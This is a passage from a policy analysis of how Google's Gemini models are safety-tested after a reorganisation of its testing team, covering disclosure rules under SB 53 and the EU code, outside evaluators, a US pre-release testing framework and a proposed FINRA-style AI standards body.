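SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. A company can therefore reorganize its staff without publishing one, as long as the framework is still accurate. Google's published framework dates from April, which suggests that the company did not think the transfer required a revision.

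The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This ban could in principle cover Google's public defence of the transfer. However, the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and it would be very hard to prove that Google's optimism was neither.

Both sets of rules therefore favour vague frameworks. A company whose framework names the head of testing and that person's manager may have to explain itself whenever either changes, but one that names nobody can move the whole team quietly. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring every framework to name both people.

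### Who has tested Gemini

Google has published little about the terms on which Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and the UK AI Security Institute tested Gemini 3. In its February 2026 report, Google presents their work as confirmation that its models follow its Frontier Safety Framework, but the report omits their findings, how long they had, and which versions of the model they saw. Google presumably chose the three specialist organisations, but it does not say in the report whether it paid them.

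The British institute is in a stronger position because the government funds it, but it has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies to give it access to their models. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google would not say whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government evaluators. Google later confirmed that the British institute had received the model only after its release. By the time of Gemini 3, the institute was getting early access, and it and Google had signed a memorandum covering access to Google's proprietary models, joint publications and shared research. This is progress, but Google could reverse it without breaking British law.

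Google repeats its framework's loose commitment to outside testing in a transparency filing with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise for another view of how close a model is to a critical level. Under the EU's code, a company needs a reason not to use outside evaluators. If King's team did lose some of its ability to test, the European default would serve the public better than Google's discretion.

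On 27 August 2026, as news of the transfer was spreading, Google DeepMind (2026) described a new way to run outside tests. Usually, either evaluators have to show the company their questions, which it could then train on, or the company has to hand over its model's weights. The new "double-blind" evaluation runs inside a sealed part of Google's cloud, and cryptographic checks confirm that neither side can see the other's material. The pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model, and its partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, according to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*.

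This would protect outside tests from developers even better than Google's internal practice of withholding individual questions, but it would not help evaluators choose what to ask. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, so the pilot does not show that Google will give evaluators the same access to its most capable models, or give it early enough to affect a release.

### Washington and Hassabis's standards body

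A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the US government to examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result works like licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. A company that had seen this might not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

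The framework could be a powerful check on Google, because officials in Washington have more leverage over a launch than any evaluator Google hires. But the public can hardly judge it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and it is unclear which Gemini models, if any, have gone through it. If government testers found a danger that King's team had missed, outsiders might never learn that either group had tested for it.

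In July 2026, three weeks before he gave up running Google DeepMind, Hassabis proposed a more open arrangement. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that Hassabis wanted the United States to lead in creating an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that regulates American brokers. The firms FINRA regulates pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

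The new body would write tests for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and would update them every quarter. Companies could at first volunteer their models for review 30 days before general release, and governments might later make the procedure compulsory. Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

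A shared body could apply the same tests to every company, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss a bad result as one evaluator's mistake. Its independence is less certain. Independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board, but Hassabis expected the private sector to provide most of the computing power and technical staff. Any testers Google lent to the body would still have careers at Google to think about. Many suitable recruits work in teams like King's, so if those teams declined, the body would have fewer good people to hire.

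### Whether outsiders can replace insiders

Defenders of the transfer can argue that if several outside bodies test every major Gemini model, it matters less whether King reports to a developer or a lobbyist. Google's managers cannot demote a British civil servant or a regulator in Brussels for reporting an alarming result, and government testers may have classified knowledge about weapons that a company lacks.

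The argument is strongest for dangers that specialists already know how to look for. An outside biologist with a helpful-only version of Gemini can test whether it helps with a known method of making a toxin, whatever has happened to King's team. Outside tests also make it riskier for Google to suppress an internal result, because an evaluator may find and publish the same thing.

Objectors reply that outsiders need insiders to tell them where to look. Under the EU's code, Google should give evaluators relevant training data and past test results, but employees decide what is relevant and must notice a strange result before they can pass it on. Anthropic's experience with METR suggests that even skilled evaluators can miss worrying behaviour without more help from the company.

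Suppose, using invented figures, that King's team catches 80 of every 100 dangers and outsiders catch half of the rest, so 10 get through. If the team catches only 60 and outsiders still catch half of the rest, 20 get through. But a weaker team might also give outsiders worse leads. If outsiders then caught only a quarter of what the team missed, 30 dangers would get through, 20 more than at first. With no outside testing, the number would also rise by 20, from 20 to 40.

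Google's defenders are more convincing about independence than about access, where the objectors have the stronger case. An outside test can expose a result that a manager would like to hide, but it is a poor substitute for knowing that developers have just changed how they train a model. Even on independence the defence is incomplete, because global affairs handles Google's dealings with regulators. The people who explain Google's tests to EU regulators may now be in the same division as the people who run them. That could help them describe the results more accurately, or make it easier to soften the results before officials see them.

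Employees can also alert regulators without Google's permission. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, and SB 53 protects CBRN testers who report to California's attorney general. A single message about a rushed test or an unexplained result could help an official decide which model to examine and what to ask for. These routes could make up for a manager who ignores a warning, but a tester who has lost touch with the Gemini developers may not learn of problems to report.
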